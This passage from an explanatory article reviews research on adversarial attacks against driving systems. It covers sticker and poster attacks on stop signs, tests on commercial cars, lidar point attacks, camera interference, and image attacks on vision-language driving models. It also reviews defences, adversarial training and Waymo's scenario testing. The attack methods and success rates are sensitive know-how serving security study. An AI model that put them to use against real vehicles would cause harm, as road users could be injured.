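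Han and colleagues ran the more relevant test by applying their networks, trained on Stanford's CheXpert dataset, without further training to 22,433 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health. The network with dual batch normalization performed about as well as the ordinary one overall and slightly worse on an enlarged heart, fluid in the lungs and partial lung collapse. The network with standard adversarial training did worse than both. According to Han and colleagues, likely causes include the different distribution of pixel brightness in the two datasets and the larger amount of data that robust training needs. The test covered only one pair of datasets and a small ε, but the result agrees with Taori and colleagues' and with the contrast tests on X-rays, mammograms and ultrasound. A hospital that expects trouble from a new scanner would probably gain more from training images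 taken on that scanner than from adversarial training.

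## Altered traffic signs tested on commercial cars

Anyone can reach a traffic sign in public, whereas attacking a medical scan requires access to the image file. But a car's camera captures the sign from many distances and angles as the car approaches, and a sticker can't control individual pixels in every frame the way PGD does. The alteration therefore has to work across many images of the same sign, though it can be far larger than the small ε used on scans.

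In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Models* (2017, presented at a computer-vision conference in 2018), Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues showed that changes to a stop sign's surface can make an image classifier misread it. They looked for changes that worked on average across varied viewing conditions. They then filmed a stop sign from a moving car and gave a research classifier called LISA-CNN the sign cropped from every tenth frame. The classifier read the unaltered sign correctly in every frame. When a poster with subtle changes covered the sign, the classifier gave the attackers' chosen wrong answer in 100% of frames. With stickers that looked like abstract art, it did so in 84.8%.

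*Defenses Against Multi-Sticker Physical Domain Attacks on Classifiers* (2021) reports successfully repeating the sticker attack on the same classifier, LISA-CNN, which misread every image and gave the attackers' chosen answer for 95.6% of them. But LISA-CNN is a very small model. According to *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification* (2019), it has three convolutional layers and one fully connected layer, and it reads images of 32 by 32 pixels. Researchers also crop its images to the sign beforehand, whereas a car has to find the sign in a whole street scene and gets many chances to do so as it approaches.

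### Thirty combinations on a parking roof

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested whether such attacks work on cars that people can buy. They presented the work at the 2025 Network and Distributed System Security Symposium (NDSS). They borrowed or rented four recent models, disclosing only that the four are among the Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson.

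The researchers tested hiding attacks, which make a system miss a real sign. They chose the three published attacks that had already worked on unfamiliar models in the physical world: RP2, from Eykholt's group, and two later ones, SIB and FTE. They didn't know how the cars' networks worked, so they prepared each attack on two publicly available detectors, YOLO v5 and Faster R-CNN. This produced six altered versions of each sign. One car recognized only stop signs, two only speed limits, and one both. That made five functions to attack, and 30 combinations of function and attack version.

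The researchers drove each car towards the sign at 5 mph from about 50 metres away, three times per combination. They ran the tests on the roof of a parking structure on sunny afternoons. An attack succeeded if the dashboard didn't show the sign when the driver needed it, which was before the car reached a stop sign or as it passed a speed limit sign.

| Attack (figures from Wang and colleagues) | Success on unfamiliar models in the original paper | Car functions fooled, prepared on YOLO v5 | Car functions fooled, prepared on Faster R-CNN |
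| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RP2 | 18.9% | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| SIB | 46.1% | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| FTE | 89.8% | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

The attacks had no effect in 28 of the 30 combinations. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers. FTE had the best published record, including a success against an unnamed commercial car, but it failed in every test.

Both successful combinations affected the stop-sign function of the same car, and both worked in all three runs. Neither attack worked on that car's speed-limit function. The car's stop-sign function was far easier to fool than the research models. Wang and colleagues suggest that the manufacturer may have tuned the system to avoid false alarms, which would make signs easier to hide, or that it may use an older network design. They reported the weakness to the manufacturer.

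Three runs are so few that even three failures rule out only success rates above 63%, with 95% confidence, by the calculation used earlier for miles without a death. Wang and colleagues reply that each run contains many separate chances to detect the sign, and that 30 runs per combination would take so long that the sunlight would change. They also estimate that their results cover at least 33.2% of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. To get that figure, they counted every car sold by all five candidate brands, including one they didn't test, and so treated one model as representative of its whole brand.

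The test also measured a display for human drivers. None of the tests involved a robotaxi, and an attentive driver would still see the sign.

### Why hiding a sign is harder than faking one

The main explanation Wang and colleagues propose for the low success rate is that many cars store a sign once they detect it. To test this, they showed a sign to a stationary car for one or three seconds, removed it, waited for up to 60 seconds, and then drove past the spot where it had been. Three of the four cars still treated the sign as present every time, and cleared it only after passing the spot. By comparison, ordinary object tracking typically keeps a detection for at most three seconds.

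With this kind of memory, a single detection defeats a hiding attack, so the attack has to succeed at every opportunity. The rule is reversed for an appearing attack, which makes the system report a sign that isn't there. One false detection is enough, because the car then stores the fake sign. If there are m independent opportunities and the attack works at opportunity j with probability pⱼ, then

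$$P(\text{hide}) = \prod_{j=1}^{m} p_j \qquad P(\text{fake}) = 1 - \prod_{j=1}^{m} (1 - p_j)$$

With ten opportunities, the results are:

| Success at each detection | Sign stays hidden | Fake sign appears |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 35% | almost 100% |
| 50% | 0.1% | 99.9% |
| 10% | almost 0% | 65% |

An attack that succeeds in nine out of ten attempts therefore hides a sign from the car on only about a third of approaches, while one that fails in most attempts can still make the car detect a fake sign on most approaches.

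Real detections are not independent, as with the pedestrian detector in low sun, because the stickers, the light and the network stay the same throughout the approach. If one detection determined all the others, the hiding and faking attacks would each succeed 90% of the time. The actual success rate for hiding would usually lie between 35% and 90%.

The chance of success also varies with distance, which can matter more. Wang and colleagues tested the three hiding attacks on the research models they were designed to fool. RP2 hid the sign in nearly every frame beyond 20 metres but in only 10% of frames between 5 and 10 metres. Its average over all distances was 56.8%, but after accounting for the car's memory of signs it has detected, they estimated that RP2 would hide the sign only 6.6% of the time. The same adjustment lowered the success rate of FTE from 47.5% to 5.2% and that of SIB from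 87.1% to 45.1%. These estimates multiply the success rates at different distances as if they were independent, so they may be somewhat too low. But if a single detection is enough to store the sign, an attack that fails in 90% of frames at one distance would still usually fail, however strongly the rates are correlated.

Memory doesn't explain all the rooftop results. The one car without it resisted every attack, and the car that two attacks fooled does store stop signs. The scoring may have had an effect similar to memory for the car without it, since an attack would presumably have counted as a failure if the car displayed the stop sign even briefly before reaching it. Still, the networks must differ a great deal in how easily these particular alterations fool them.

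The low test speed probably also made the signs harder to hide than they would be on a street. Wang and colleagues chose 5 mph because it was the parking structure's speed limit. A car takes about 13 seconds to cover 30 metres at that speed, but only about 2.2 seconds at 30 mph. If the car has to detect a sign for one second to store it, it has roughly 13 chances at 5 mph and two at 30 mph. An attack that works half the time at each chance would then succeed about once in 8,000 approaches at 5 mph and once in four at 30 mph.

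The 6.67% also doesn't cover fake signs, which the researchers didn't test on the four cars. On research models unfamiliar to the attacker, they estimated success rates of 12.4% for SIB's hiding attack and 64.2% for its appearing attack. Sign memory protects against hiding attacks but makes appearing attacks easier. A fake stop sign could make a car brake suddenly if the car acts on the signs it recognizes.

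### Four defences compared

*Revisiting Adversarial Perception Attacks and Defense Methods on Autonomous Driving Systems* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared ways to protect the networks themselves. It used a version of YOLOv8 that detects only stop signs, and the network in OpenPilot, Comma.ai's open-source driver-assistance system. OpenPilot's network estimates the distance to the vehicle ahead from camera images, so an attack that makes this vehicle seem further away could delay braking.

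The strongest attack on distance was Auto-PGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its step size automatically. When the vehicle ahead was within 20 metres, altering the part of the image that showed it increased the estimated distance by an average of 34.45 metres. Random noise increased it by only 0.30 metres. The linear classifier in the previous section showed the same contrast between noise and deliberate attack.

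Chen and colleagues then tried four kinds of defence. Image processing blurs the image, reduces the number of brightness levels, or resizes and pads it at random to try to destroy the perturbation. For adversarial training, they retrained the networks on a mixture of images from four attacks. Contrastive learning trains a network to represent two altered versions of the same image similarly and different images differently. Diffusion-based cleaning uses an image-generating model to reconstruct what the image probably looked like before the attack.

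| Defence (figures from Chen and colleagues) | Distance error within 20 m, Auto-PGD | Distance error at 60–80 m, Auto-PGD | Stop signs found under RP2 | Added time per image |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 34.45 m | 8.49 m | 83.8% | none |
| Median blurring | 25.57 m | 2.20 m | 83.6% | about 20 ms |
| Random resizing and padding | 5.04 m | −21.25 m | 81.3% | about 20 ms |
| Fewer brightness levels | 28.87 m | 0.94 m | 83.8% | about 20 ms |
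| Adversarial training, mixed attacks | 5.84 m | 1.47 m | 89.0% | none |
| Contrastive learning | no test | no test | 79.3% to 100%, depending on training images | none |
| Diffusion-based cleaning | 4.98 m | −3.77 m | 90.0% | 1 to 2 s |

A negative error means the vehicle ahead seems too close. Random resizing works well at short range but makes a distant vehicle appear more than 20 metres closer than it is, which could cause needless braking. Diffusion-based cleaning gives some of the best results, but a car at 30 mph travels 13 to 27 metres while the system cleans one image. None of the image-processing methods helped against RP2, the attack most like real stickers.

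Mixed adversarial training looks like the best practical choice, since it adds no delay once the car is on the road. Chen and colleagues warn that it damages distance estimates at long range, where the average error reached −43.04 metres. But that figure comes from the test with random noise, the weakest attack. Under the other three attacks, the same network's errors at that range were between 0.16 and 1.47 metres. Someone should repeat the measurement before concluding that robustness at short range reduces accuracy at long range.

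Training against one attack also did not reliably protect a detector against another. Chen and colleagues trained one detector only on RP2 sticker images and tested it on images altered by a one-step gradient attack. Its mean average precision, a score that falls when a detector misses signs or raises false alarms, was 40.8%, compared with 72.7% without any defence. A detector trained on the one-step attack found 87.6% of stop signs under RP2, slightly more than the undefended one. Under the one-step attack, detectors retrained with contrastive learning found between 52% and 59% of the signs, fewer than the 61% found without a defence.

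Two features of the experiment probably make the defences look better than they are. The mixed training and test images came from the same stock of attacked images, so the scores don't measure how the retrained network would perform if an attacker searched it for new weaknesses. And the undefended detector found 63% of stop signs under random noise but 89% under Auto-PGD, which should be a much stronger attack. Either the noise was much larger or Auto-PGD was badly suited to this detector, and withstanding a weak attack is little evidence that a defence works.

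### Lidar and whole driving systems

All of these attacks target cameras. An attacker could also target lidar, which represents the scene as a cloud of points, by trying to add, remove or shift some of them. Chandorkar, Krink and colleagues (2026), in *Comprehensive Robustness Analysis of LiDAR-based 3D Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, compared two recent lidar detectors with two older ones and concluded that the recent ones are just as vulnerable.

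On Waymo's public dataset, shifting points reduced average precision for cars by 91.0% in CenterPoint, an older detector, and by 88.5% in the more recent FocalFormer3D. On another dataset, nuScenes, the reductions were 65.5% and 38.9%, so calling the newer detector "as vulnerable" is a slight simplification. But despite its higher accuracy on unaltered data, FocalFormer3D still lost 81.5% of its average precision on nuScenes for pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, the people a missed detection is most likely to kill.

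These losses come from white-box attacks, which use full knowledge of the detector. Chandorkar and colleagues also tried one black-box attack, which doesn't use that knowledge. It typically reduced performance by less than 2.6%.

A detector's errors may not cause a crash, so Sahu, Hazra and colleagues (2026), in *AD2*, measured the effect of attacks on driving. They attacked only the cameras of two research driving systems, Transfuser and Interfuser, in the CARLA simulator. The attacks imitated electromagnetic interference, ghost objects added to the image, and blur from sound waves that disturb the camera's stabilizer. None involved altered signs or used knowledge of the driving systems.

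CARLA's driving score is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty factor for each violation, such as 0.6 for hitting another vehicle. With blur in every frame, Transfuser's score fell from 100 to 0.13, which is the source of the paper's headline drop of up to 99%. Transfuser completed 65% of the route, but its violations lowered the score as much as about twelve collisions with other vehicles would. Interfuser's score fell from 74.24 to 1.47.

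These are the worst cases on a single 1,130-metre route, and the other results vary widely. Strong interference in every frame stopped Transfuser almost immediately, but the same interference in every fourth frame left its score at 100. Interfuser, which had timed out without an attack because it drove too cautiously, scored 100 in three of the attacked runs. One route is too little data to distinguish the effect of a milder attack from chance differences in traffic. The collapse under continuous blur is too large to attribute to chance, but continuous blur is closer to disabling a camera than to subtly deceiving it.

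Sahu and colleagues propose detecting attacks instead of resisting them. Their detector compares overlapping camera views and successive frames, and it classified all 4,450 test samples correctly. But they trained it on the same three attacks used in the test, so the result is weak evidence of how it would perform on other attacks.

### Were the commercial cars robust, or the attackers badly informed?

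One explanation for the low success rate on commercial cars is that tests of a component overstate the danger to the whole system. Wang and colleagues' recalculation supports this for hidden signs. Even if the attacker had full knowledge of the network, RP2's success rate would fall from 56.8% to 6.6% once the car stores the signs it detects. But SIB would still succeed 45.1% of the time, and its designers hadn't tried to overcome sign memory. An attacker who knew about the memory could concentrate on the distances at which the attack is weakest.

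Whole systems don't always compensate for errors in one part, either. In *AD2*, attacks on the cameras alone were enough to severely disrupt the driving. In *Off the Rails*, Bouzidi, Mkpong and colleagues (2026) attacked planners that choose among candidate paths and apply no separate safety check afterwards. With full knowledge of the planner, they caused collisions in up to about half of the scenarios in a driving benchmark.

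The other explanation for the attacks' failure is that the researchers knew nothing about the cars' networks. The gap between 91% and 2.6% in the lidar study supports this explanation. However, the black-box attack in that study also used a different method and changed the points under tight constraints, so lack of knowledge may not explain the whole gap.

However, an attacker's lack of knowledge about a car's model does not reliably protect the car. *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues, 2025) tested three driving models that combine vision with a language model, using altered images on simulated bus shelters and billboards. An image designed for one model was 73% to 91% as effective on another and affected 64.7% to 79.4% of frames during the critical part of the approach. Transfer was stronger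 between models with related vision components. If manufacturers build on the same few publicly available networks, attacks could transfer between their cars more easily than they did on the parking roof.

Both explanations are probably partly right. Sign memory should keep making signs harder to hide, whoever the attacker is, but protection that depends on secrecy disappears if the network leaks or resembles a public one. Neither memory nor secrecy protected the car whose stop-sign function failed in every run of two attacks. The average of 6.67% across four cars is irrelevant to owners of that model, and someone who rented the same model could find the weakness by trial and error, as Wang and colleagues did. The manufacturer is better placed than any outside researcher to look for other weaknesses, because it can attack its complete system, including the memory, with full knowledge of the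 network and at normal driving speeds.

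## Training driving systems against attacks and dangerous traffic

A car with a perfect view of the road can still crash when another driver pulls out in front of it. Researchers have extended adversarial training to this danger by letting the adversary control other road users instead of pixels. They then train the driving policy, the function that turns the car's observations into steering and speed, to cope with the resulting traffic. Few real drivers want to cause a crash, so the adversary mostly serves to find situations that are rare in recorded driving.

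The formula keeps its shape:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{s\sim D}\Big[\max_{a\in A(s)} C(\pi_\theta,\ s,\ a)\Big]$$

Here s is a traffic scene from a collection D, a is a set of movements for the other road users, and A(s) contains the sets of movements that are plausible in that scene. The cost C is high if the policy π with parameters θ crashes, leaves the road or makes little progress. The adversary picks the plausible movements with the highest cost, and training adjusts θ to lower that cost on average.

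The car's actions change the scene, so the adversary has to find a conflict with the path the car will actually take, and that path changes as training updates the driving policy.

### Why the conflicts have to be plausible

Suppose a car is travelling at 30 mph, and the adversary can steer an oncoming car, also at 30 mph, across the centre line when the two are 10 metres apart. They will collide in about 0.37 seconds. Even if the car brakes hard at once, it loses only about 7 mph before the impact. If the loss depends only on whether the car crashes, it is the same whatever the policy does, so no change in θ can lower it and the policy learns nothing from the scene.

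An adversary free to choose any movement would almost always make a crash unavoidable, because that gives the policy the highest loss. The policy might then learn that it can avoid crashing only by staying parked. The set A(s) prevents this by restricting which movements the adversary can choose, much as ε limits an attack on pixels, but no single number measures how plausible a manoeuvre is. Developers instead rule out impossible accelerations, take paths from models of human driving, or limit how many vehicles may behave badly. Limits that are too tight also exclude the rare behaviour that developers wanted the policy to practise handling.

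### One round of training

Researchers were already generating dangerous traffic to expose failures in driving systems when Zhang and Li (2023), in *CAT*, proposed closed-loop adversarial training, which keeps creating new conflicts for a policy while it learns in a simulator. In outline, one round of such training works like this:

1. Load a recorded traffic scene and let the current policy drive the car through it.
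2. Choose another vehicle and generate several paths that it could have taken instead of its recorded one.
3. Reject the implausible paths, and pick the remaining one that is most likely to cause a conflict with the car.
4. Run the scene again with the altered path, and record how the policy reacts and what it costs.
5. Update the policy so that low-cost reactions become more likely, then repeat with another scene.

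Zhang and Li treat the search for a dangerous scene as a product of ordinary motion-prediction problems, so standard prediction methods can do most of the work. An invented example shows why multiplying probabilities helps with step 3:

| Path of the other vehicle | Chance that a driver takes it | Chance that it hits the car | Product |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stays in its lane | 0.90 | 0.001 | 0.0009 |
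| Cuts in sharply | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.015 |
| Turns around on a motorway | 0.00001 | 0.90 | 0.000009 |

Training uses the sharp cut-in because it has the highest product. The U-turn would be more dangerous, but hardly anyone would do it. Once the policy has learned to leave a larger gap, the cut-in might hit the car only 1% of the time. Its product would then fall to 0.0005, and the adversary would have to search for a different conflict. The search therefore has to continue throughout training, just as PGD has to attack each new version of an image classifier.

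Zhang and Li used hundreds of scenes from real driving datasets in MetaDrive, a lightweight driving simulator. They report that the trained policy drove more safely on held-out scenes, both as recorded and with altered traffic.

### Scenarios from a language model

*Adversarial Generation and Collaborative Evolution of Safety-Critical Scenarios for Autonomous Vehicles* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) presents SCENGE, a method that starts from a short description of an uneventful scene rather than from recorded traffic, as CAT does. A large language model adds a threat, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked truck. To keep the threat realistic, the model draws on 27 traffic regulations, 100 driving-test questions and 14 types of situation that commonly precede crashes. SCENGE then converts the description into code for the CARLA simulator.

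A second stage adds ten background vehicles and alters the paths of the four with the most influence on the conflict. An optimizer moves these four closer to the car and into its line of sight to the threat, while penalizing jerky movement. Altering six vehicles caused fewer collisions than altering two. Liu and colleagues suspect that too many badly behaved vehicles create obvious chaos, so the policy drives cautiously. Thirty licensed drivers watched videos of the scenarios and rated their plausibility 4.8 out of 5 on average.

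Liu and colleagues trained a driving policy by trial and error (reinforcement learning) on eight routes for each of eight traffic situations, then tested it on the two remaining routes for each. The policy collided in 3.1% of test scenes after training with SCENGE, 4.3% after training with the best earlier scenario generator, and 13.5% to 21.6% after training with four others.

These results don't include a policy without adversarial training, so we can't tell from them how much the training helped. (The paper's text describes 3.1% as the reduction in collisions, but in the results table it is the collision rate.) The lead over the best earlier generator is also small. If the test used ten scenarios per route, as the paper's other experiments did, it had 160 scenarios, and the difference between 3.1% and 4.3% is about two collisions.

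The policies in this experiment were probably easy to improve. SCENGE's scenarios made three reinforcement-learning policies crash 82% of the time on average. The driving score of LMDrive, which is built on a large vision-language model, fell only from 87.7 to 80.4, though Liu and colleagues had redesigned the routes for it.

### A world model as the adversary

In *World Models as Adversaries*, Nie, Mei and colleagues (2026) generate dangerous traffic with the planner's own world model instead of a separate scenario generator. Many recent planners include a world model, a network that has learned from recorded driving to predict how other road users will move. It builds each prediction from a fixed vocabulary of short movements, much as a language model builds text from words. Nie and colleagues added a switch that sets each road user to "background" or "attack", and trained the network to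 make the attackers as troublesome as possible. Attackers use the same vocabulary of movements as normal traffic, and each scene can have at most two attackers.

With two attackers, the training has to work out which one caused the trouble. It reruns the scene with one attacker switched back to normal and compares the planner's scores:

$$\Delta_i = U(A \setminus \{i\}) - U(A)$$

Here U is the planner's score, A is the group of attackers, and Δ is attacker i's credit. If the planner scores 0.5 against both vehicles and 0.9 without the first, the first vehicle gets 0.4 credit. A second term rewards the pair jointly, since one vehicle may be harmless unless the other blocks the way out.

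Nie and colleagues then froze the adversary and trained the planner against it. They used regret to decide which attacks should get more weight. Regret is the original planner's score in an attacked scene minus the new planner's score in the same scene. If a crash is unavoidable and both planners crash, the regret is zero, so scenes that are hard for every planner don't dominate the training. They also penalized the planner for driving worse in ordinary traffic than it did before.

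In the learned world, the planner's average score over its worst cases under attack rose from 0.8660 to 0.9095. In the same paper's separate comparison of training procedures, the baseline scored 0.8467 and the finished planner 0.8919. The gain was a little over 0.04 in both results. The average score under attack rose by only 0.0119, so training helped mainly with the worst cases, as intended.

Nie and colleagues also tested the planner outside the learned world, in simulations from nuPlan, a benchmark based on recorded driving, and InterPlan, which has more difficult interactions:

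| Benchmark score out of 100 (figures from Nie and colleagues) | Original planner | After adversarial training | PDM-Closed, a rule-based planner |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| nuPlan, random scenes, reactive traffic | 90.04 | 90.71 | 91.64 |
| nuPlan, hard scenes, replayed traffic | 77.45 | 80.05 | 65.08 |
| InterPlan, all scenes | 56.64 | 58.74 | 69.64 |
| InterPlan, rare scenes | 34.89 | 40.70 | 45.93 |

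The planner improved most in rare scenes and did no worse in ordinary ones. But PDM-Closed, which relies largely on hand-written rules and had no adversarial training, still did better on InterPlan. For developers who care about the situations InterPlan tests, which planner they choose matters more than the adversarial training.

The results also depended heavily on the details of the training. When Nie and colleagues minimized the average loss over attacks instead of concentrating on the worst ones, the score on hard nuPlan scenes was 76.80, slightly below the original planner's. When they removed the penalty for worse ordinary driving, the score on random scenes fell to 88.60. Clean and robust accuracy conflict in medical imaging too, but here a constraint largely removed the conflict. Training the planner and adversary at the same time took more than twice as much computation, and one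 of three runs failed.

The adversary also lowered the scores of five planners that weren't used in its training, so the weaknesses it exploits aren't unique to one planner. Under attack, the adversarially trained planner had the highest score of the seven, 74.53. It lost 3.14 points, which was less than the original planner's 4.15 but more than any of the other five lost. This is a modest result for a planner trained against the same adversary, even considering that it started from a higher score and that the adversary had learned by attacking the original planner.

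### Attacks inside an end-to-end network

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Module-wise Adaptive Adversarial Training for End-to-end Autonomous Driving*, applied adversarial training to UniAD and VAD, two networks that handle perception, prediction and planning together. (This group is not the one behind TRADES.) During training, their method, MA2T, perturbs both the camera images and the signals that pass between parts of the network. An outside attacker could hardly reach those internal signals, but perturbing them trains the planner to handle the flawed information it regularly receives from the tracking module.

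The inner search raises the combined loss of all the modules, because an attack on one module's loss may have little effect on the final path. Training also adjusts the weight of each module's loss every 100 batches so that no module improves at the expense of the rest. For UniAD, three passes through the data gave most of the benefit, and each took about a day.

Zhang and colleagues measured planning error, the average distance in metres between the network's planned path and the human driver's recorded path over the next three seconds:

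| Planning error (figures from Zhang and colleagues) | Unaltered images | PGD | AutoAttack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UniAD, ordinary training | 1.08 m | 2.43 m | 2.55 m |
| UniAD, standard PGD training | 1.46 m | 2.00 m | 2.31 m |
| UniAD, MA2T | 1.28 m | 1.72 m | 1.78 m |
| VAD, ordinary training | 0.73 m | 0.93 m | 1.35 m |
| VAD, standard PGD training | 1.26 m | 1.31 m | 1.42 m |
| VAD, MA2T | 1.08 m | 0.89 m | 1.24 m |

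MA2T is clearly better than standard adversarial training for UniAD. For VAD, it looks like a poor trade-off, since it lowers the error under AutoAttack by 0.11 metres but raises the error on unaltered images by 0.35 metres. VAD with MA2T also planned better under PGD than without any attack, which is odd because PGD is meant to find the worst case. PGD attacked the combined loss and may have damaged other tasks more than planning, so these figures could understate the danger to the planned path. When Zhang and colleagues aimed the attack at planning and also let it perturb the internal signals, the error of the ordinary UniAD reached 5.97 metres, and MA2T reduced it to 2.48 metres.

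They also reported that MA2T lowered the planning error by an average of 0.15 metres across images with natural corruption simulated in software, namely snow, frost, spatter, low contrast and two kinds of noise. On unaltered images, however, it raised UniAD's planning error by 0.20 metres. Taken at face value, these figures mean that MA2T would reduce the average error only if the car spent more than 57% of its time in such conditions. The tests also don't account for slippery roads, because the snow is only added to the images.

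In a closed-loop test in CARLA, an attack lowered the driving score of the ordinary VAD from 37.72 to 25.64. For VAD with MA2T under attack, the results table gives 35.39 but the text gives 26.87, so the training recovered either most of the lost score or very little of it. UniAD lost only 1.5 points under attack, so there was little for the training to recover. The CARLA test did not include the corrupted images, so there is no evidence that the smaller planning errors in snow prevented any crashes.

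### Evidence outside the training simulator

The results differ most in how far each test was from the conditions of training:

| Where the trained system drove | Results of adversarial training | What the test left out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The training simulator | Safer driving on held-out scenes (Zhang and Li); 3.1% collisions on held-out routes (Liu and colleagues) | Anything that the simulator gets wrong |
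| Another simulator | Up to 5.81 points more on InterPlan (Nie and colleagues) | Real sensors and real road users |
| Replayed real data | Paths 21.7% closer to the human driver's (Liu and colleagues); smaller errors under most attacks (Zhang and colleagues) | The effects of the car's own actions |
| A real vehicle | None | |

For the replayed data, Liu and colleagues picked 140 segments by hand from nuScenes, a dataset of real driving, that contain a possible danger, such as a pedestrian at the roadside. After SCENGE training, the policy's path was 21.7% closer to the recorded one than before. This suggests that the training did not make the policy useless on real images, but it is weak evidence of safety. In a replay, the next image comes from the human driver's position whatever the policy decides. If the policy slowed down for a pedestrian whom the human passed at full speed, its error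 would increase. The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of dangerous scenarios from that of additional training.

Liu and colleagues tested the generated scenarios with a real vehicle, whose make they keep confidential, on a closed road. In 11 of 15 runs, the vehicle reacted too late to a pedestrian emerging from behind an obstacle. In 9 of 15 runs, it failed to avoid a scooter while turning left. These results show that the scenarios can expose weaknesses in a real car. But Liu and colleagues don't describe this car as adversarially trained, so the runs can't show whether training on such scenarios would have prevented the failures.

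### What a policy loses when it leaves the simulator

Two 2026 studies of simulator-trained policies give an idea of how much of the benefit might carry over to real vehicles, though neither used the kind of adversary described above. In *Sim2Real-AD*, Huang, Wan and colleagues (2026) adapted a policy trained in CARLA with a perfect overhead map of its surroundings. A real vehicle has no such map, so they built an approximate one from a single front camera. They also replaced the simulator's direct steering and throttle commands with a desired curvature and speed, which any vehicle can convert into its own controls.

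They measured how much these changes reduced performance while the policy was still in CARLA. The original policy completed 57% of the test routes without a collision or other failure. It completed 37% with the new controls, and 27% when the camera-based map was added, even after further training to adapt to it. The reconstructed map showed the road ahead fairly well but hardly ever put vehicles, pedestrians or traffic lights in exactly the right place. An evasive manoeuvre that the policy learned from exact positions may not work with inexact ones.

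Huang and colleagues then installed the policy in a full-size electric Ford van without any training on real roads. It succeeded in 18 of 20 runs following another car, 16 of 20 avoiding a stationary obstacle, and 15 of 20 at a stop sign. These rates are higher than in the simulator because the tasks were much easier. Each run tested one task in isolation, with a speed limit of 15 km/h. All the tests took place on one day. With so few runs, 15 successes in 20 are compatible with a true success rate between about 53% and 89%.

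A second policy, trained with a simpler reward, used the same camera map and controls in the van but succeeded at the stop sign in only 2 of 20 runs. In the simulator, the first policy had completed 27% of its routes and the second 20%. The simulator ranked them correctly but gave little indication of how much their performance would differ on the road. An improvement from adversarial training could likewise be much larger or smaller in a real car than in simulation.

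The policy, which Huang and colleagues had trained in one simulated town, also failed in other towns. Its success rate in four others in the same simulator was between 0% and 10%, even with the perfect map and original controls. They distinguish this gap in roads and tasks from the gap in sensors and vehicle dynamics, which is the only one their method closes. Adversarial traffic partly addresses the gap in roads and tasks by varying what other road users do, but it doesn't add new junctions or road layouts.

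Rowe, Girgis and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving*, produced difficult traffic by self-play, in which copies of one policy control all the vehicles in a scene. Their simulator, Gigapixel, is very fast because it draws road users as plain boxes. The researchers then adapted the policy's perception to real camera images and tested it in HUGSIM, a photorealistic simulator reconstructed from real scenes. The policy scored 33.2, while a network of the same design trained to imitate human drivers scored 20.7.

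That gain depended on how the network's perception was adapted from box drawings to real images. Training normally pushes the network's internal representation of a real image towards its representation of the matching box drawing. When Rowe and colleagues left this step out but kept the same practice traffic, the score fell to 18.5, below that of the imitation-trained network.

In HUGSIM's most adversarial scenes, a stronger version of the self-play policy scored 21.6, against 32.5 for its imitation-trained counterpart. Rowe and colleagues found that the imitation-trained policy tended to drive fast and so escaped vehicles that were trying to hit it, while the self-play policy gave way and often got stuck. Over all the scenes, the self-play policy's collisions happened at an average of 1.95 metres per second, against 5.27 for the imitation-trained policy, so a passenger might well prefer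 the self-play policy despite its lower score.

None of these papers reports a controlled road trial of adversarial training. Such a trial would run two versions of a policy, identical except for the adversarial training, through the same staged conflicts in the same vehicle. Huang and colleagues already compared two rewards this way. If the ordinary version failed in 73% of runs, as the confidential car did with the hidden pedestrian, about 25 runs per version, rather than millions of miles, would give an 80% chance of detecting that adversarial training had halved the failures.

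## Testing a robotaxi on rare crashes before release

A fleet must drive hundreds of millions of miles to build a convincing record on fatal crashes, so a company needs other evidence before it removes the human driver. In scenario-based testing, the company stages dangerous situations and counts how many the car gets through. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) describes how Waymo did this before it started driverless rides in San Francisco and central Phoenix. All six authors worked for Waymo.

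The programme covers situations in which another road user, such as a driver running a red light, forces the car to brake or swerve at once. Waymo tests for broken sensors and similar faults separately.

### Building a library of conflicts

Waymo's engineers begin by listing combinations of road user, position, manoeuvre and road layout. They discard combinations that can't occur in the operational design domain and those that can't lead to a crash, such as two oncoming cars that both turn right. They also note complications like low sun, a steep hill or a parked van that blocks the view.

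The engineers then compare the list with records of real crashes to find types of conflict they have missed. Police reports contain little about the seconds before an impact, and some kinds of crash often go unreported. Video from dashcams and from studies of people's everyday driving fills part of this gap and supplies realistic speeds. The engineers use expert judgement to turn each type of conflict into specific tests. For example, if a car pulls out of a driveway in front of the robotaxi, they assume that parked cars make a difference but extra lanes on the far side do not.

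For San Francisco and central Phoenix, Waymo's engineers started from the scenario library for Chandler, a Phoenix suburb where the company already operated. In test drives with a person behind the wheel, Waymo's vehicles encountered eight to nine times as many pedestrians in the new areas as in Chandler. Crowds of more than 20 people were 50 times as likely in San Francisco, and people on scooters or skateboards passed close and fast 17 times as often in the new areas. The engineers added scenarios such as a pedestrian breaking away from a crowd or jumping from the back of a double-parked truck.

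The finished library had over 13,000 scenarios, 48% of them with pedestrians or cyclists and 52% with other vehicles. The engineers sorted them into 35 safety groups by type of conflict, so that good results in one group couldn't hide bad results in another.

### The simulator and the test track

Waymo runs all the scored tests in simulation, but most of the sensor data come from a closed track. Drivers act out the conflict at a safe distance, with mannequins in place of pedestrians where necessary. Engineers then change the positions or speeds in the recording to create a near-collision. They use only simulated sensor data when a scenario would be too dangerous to stage or needs something the track lacks, such as a light-rail train.

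The simulator runs the same perception, prediction and planning software as the car. It slows each part to a speed that the real car's computer exceeds 95% of the time, because the simulated car would otherwise react too fast. When Waymo repeated the whole evaluation about ten times with identical software, a safety group's collision score rarely changed by more than 1.5%.

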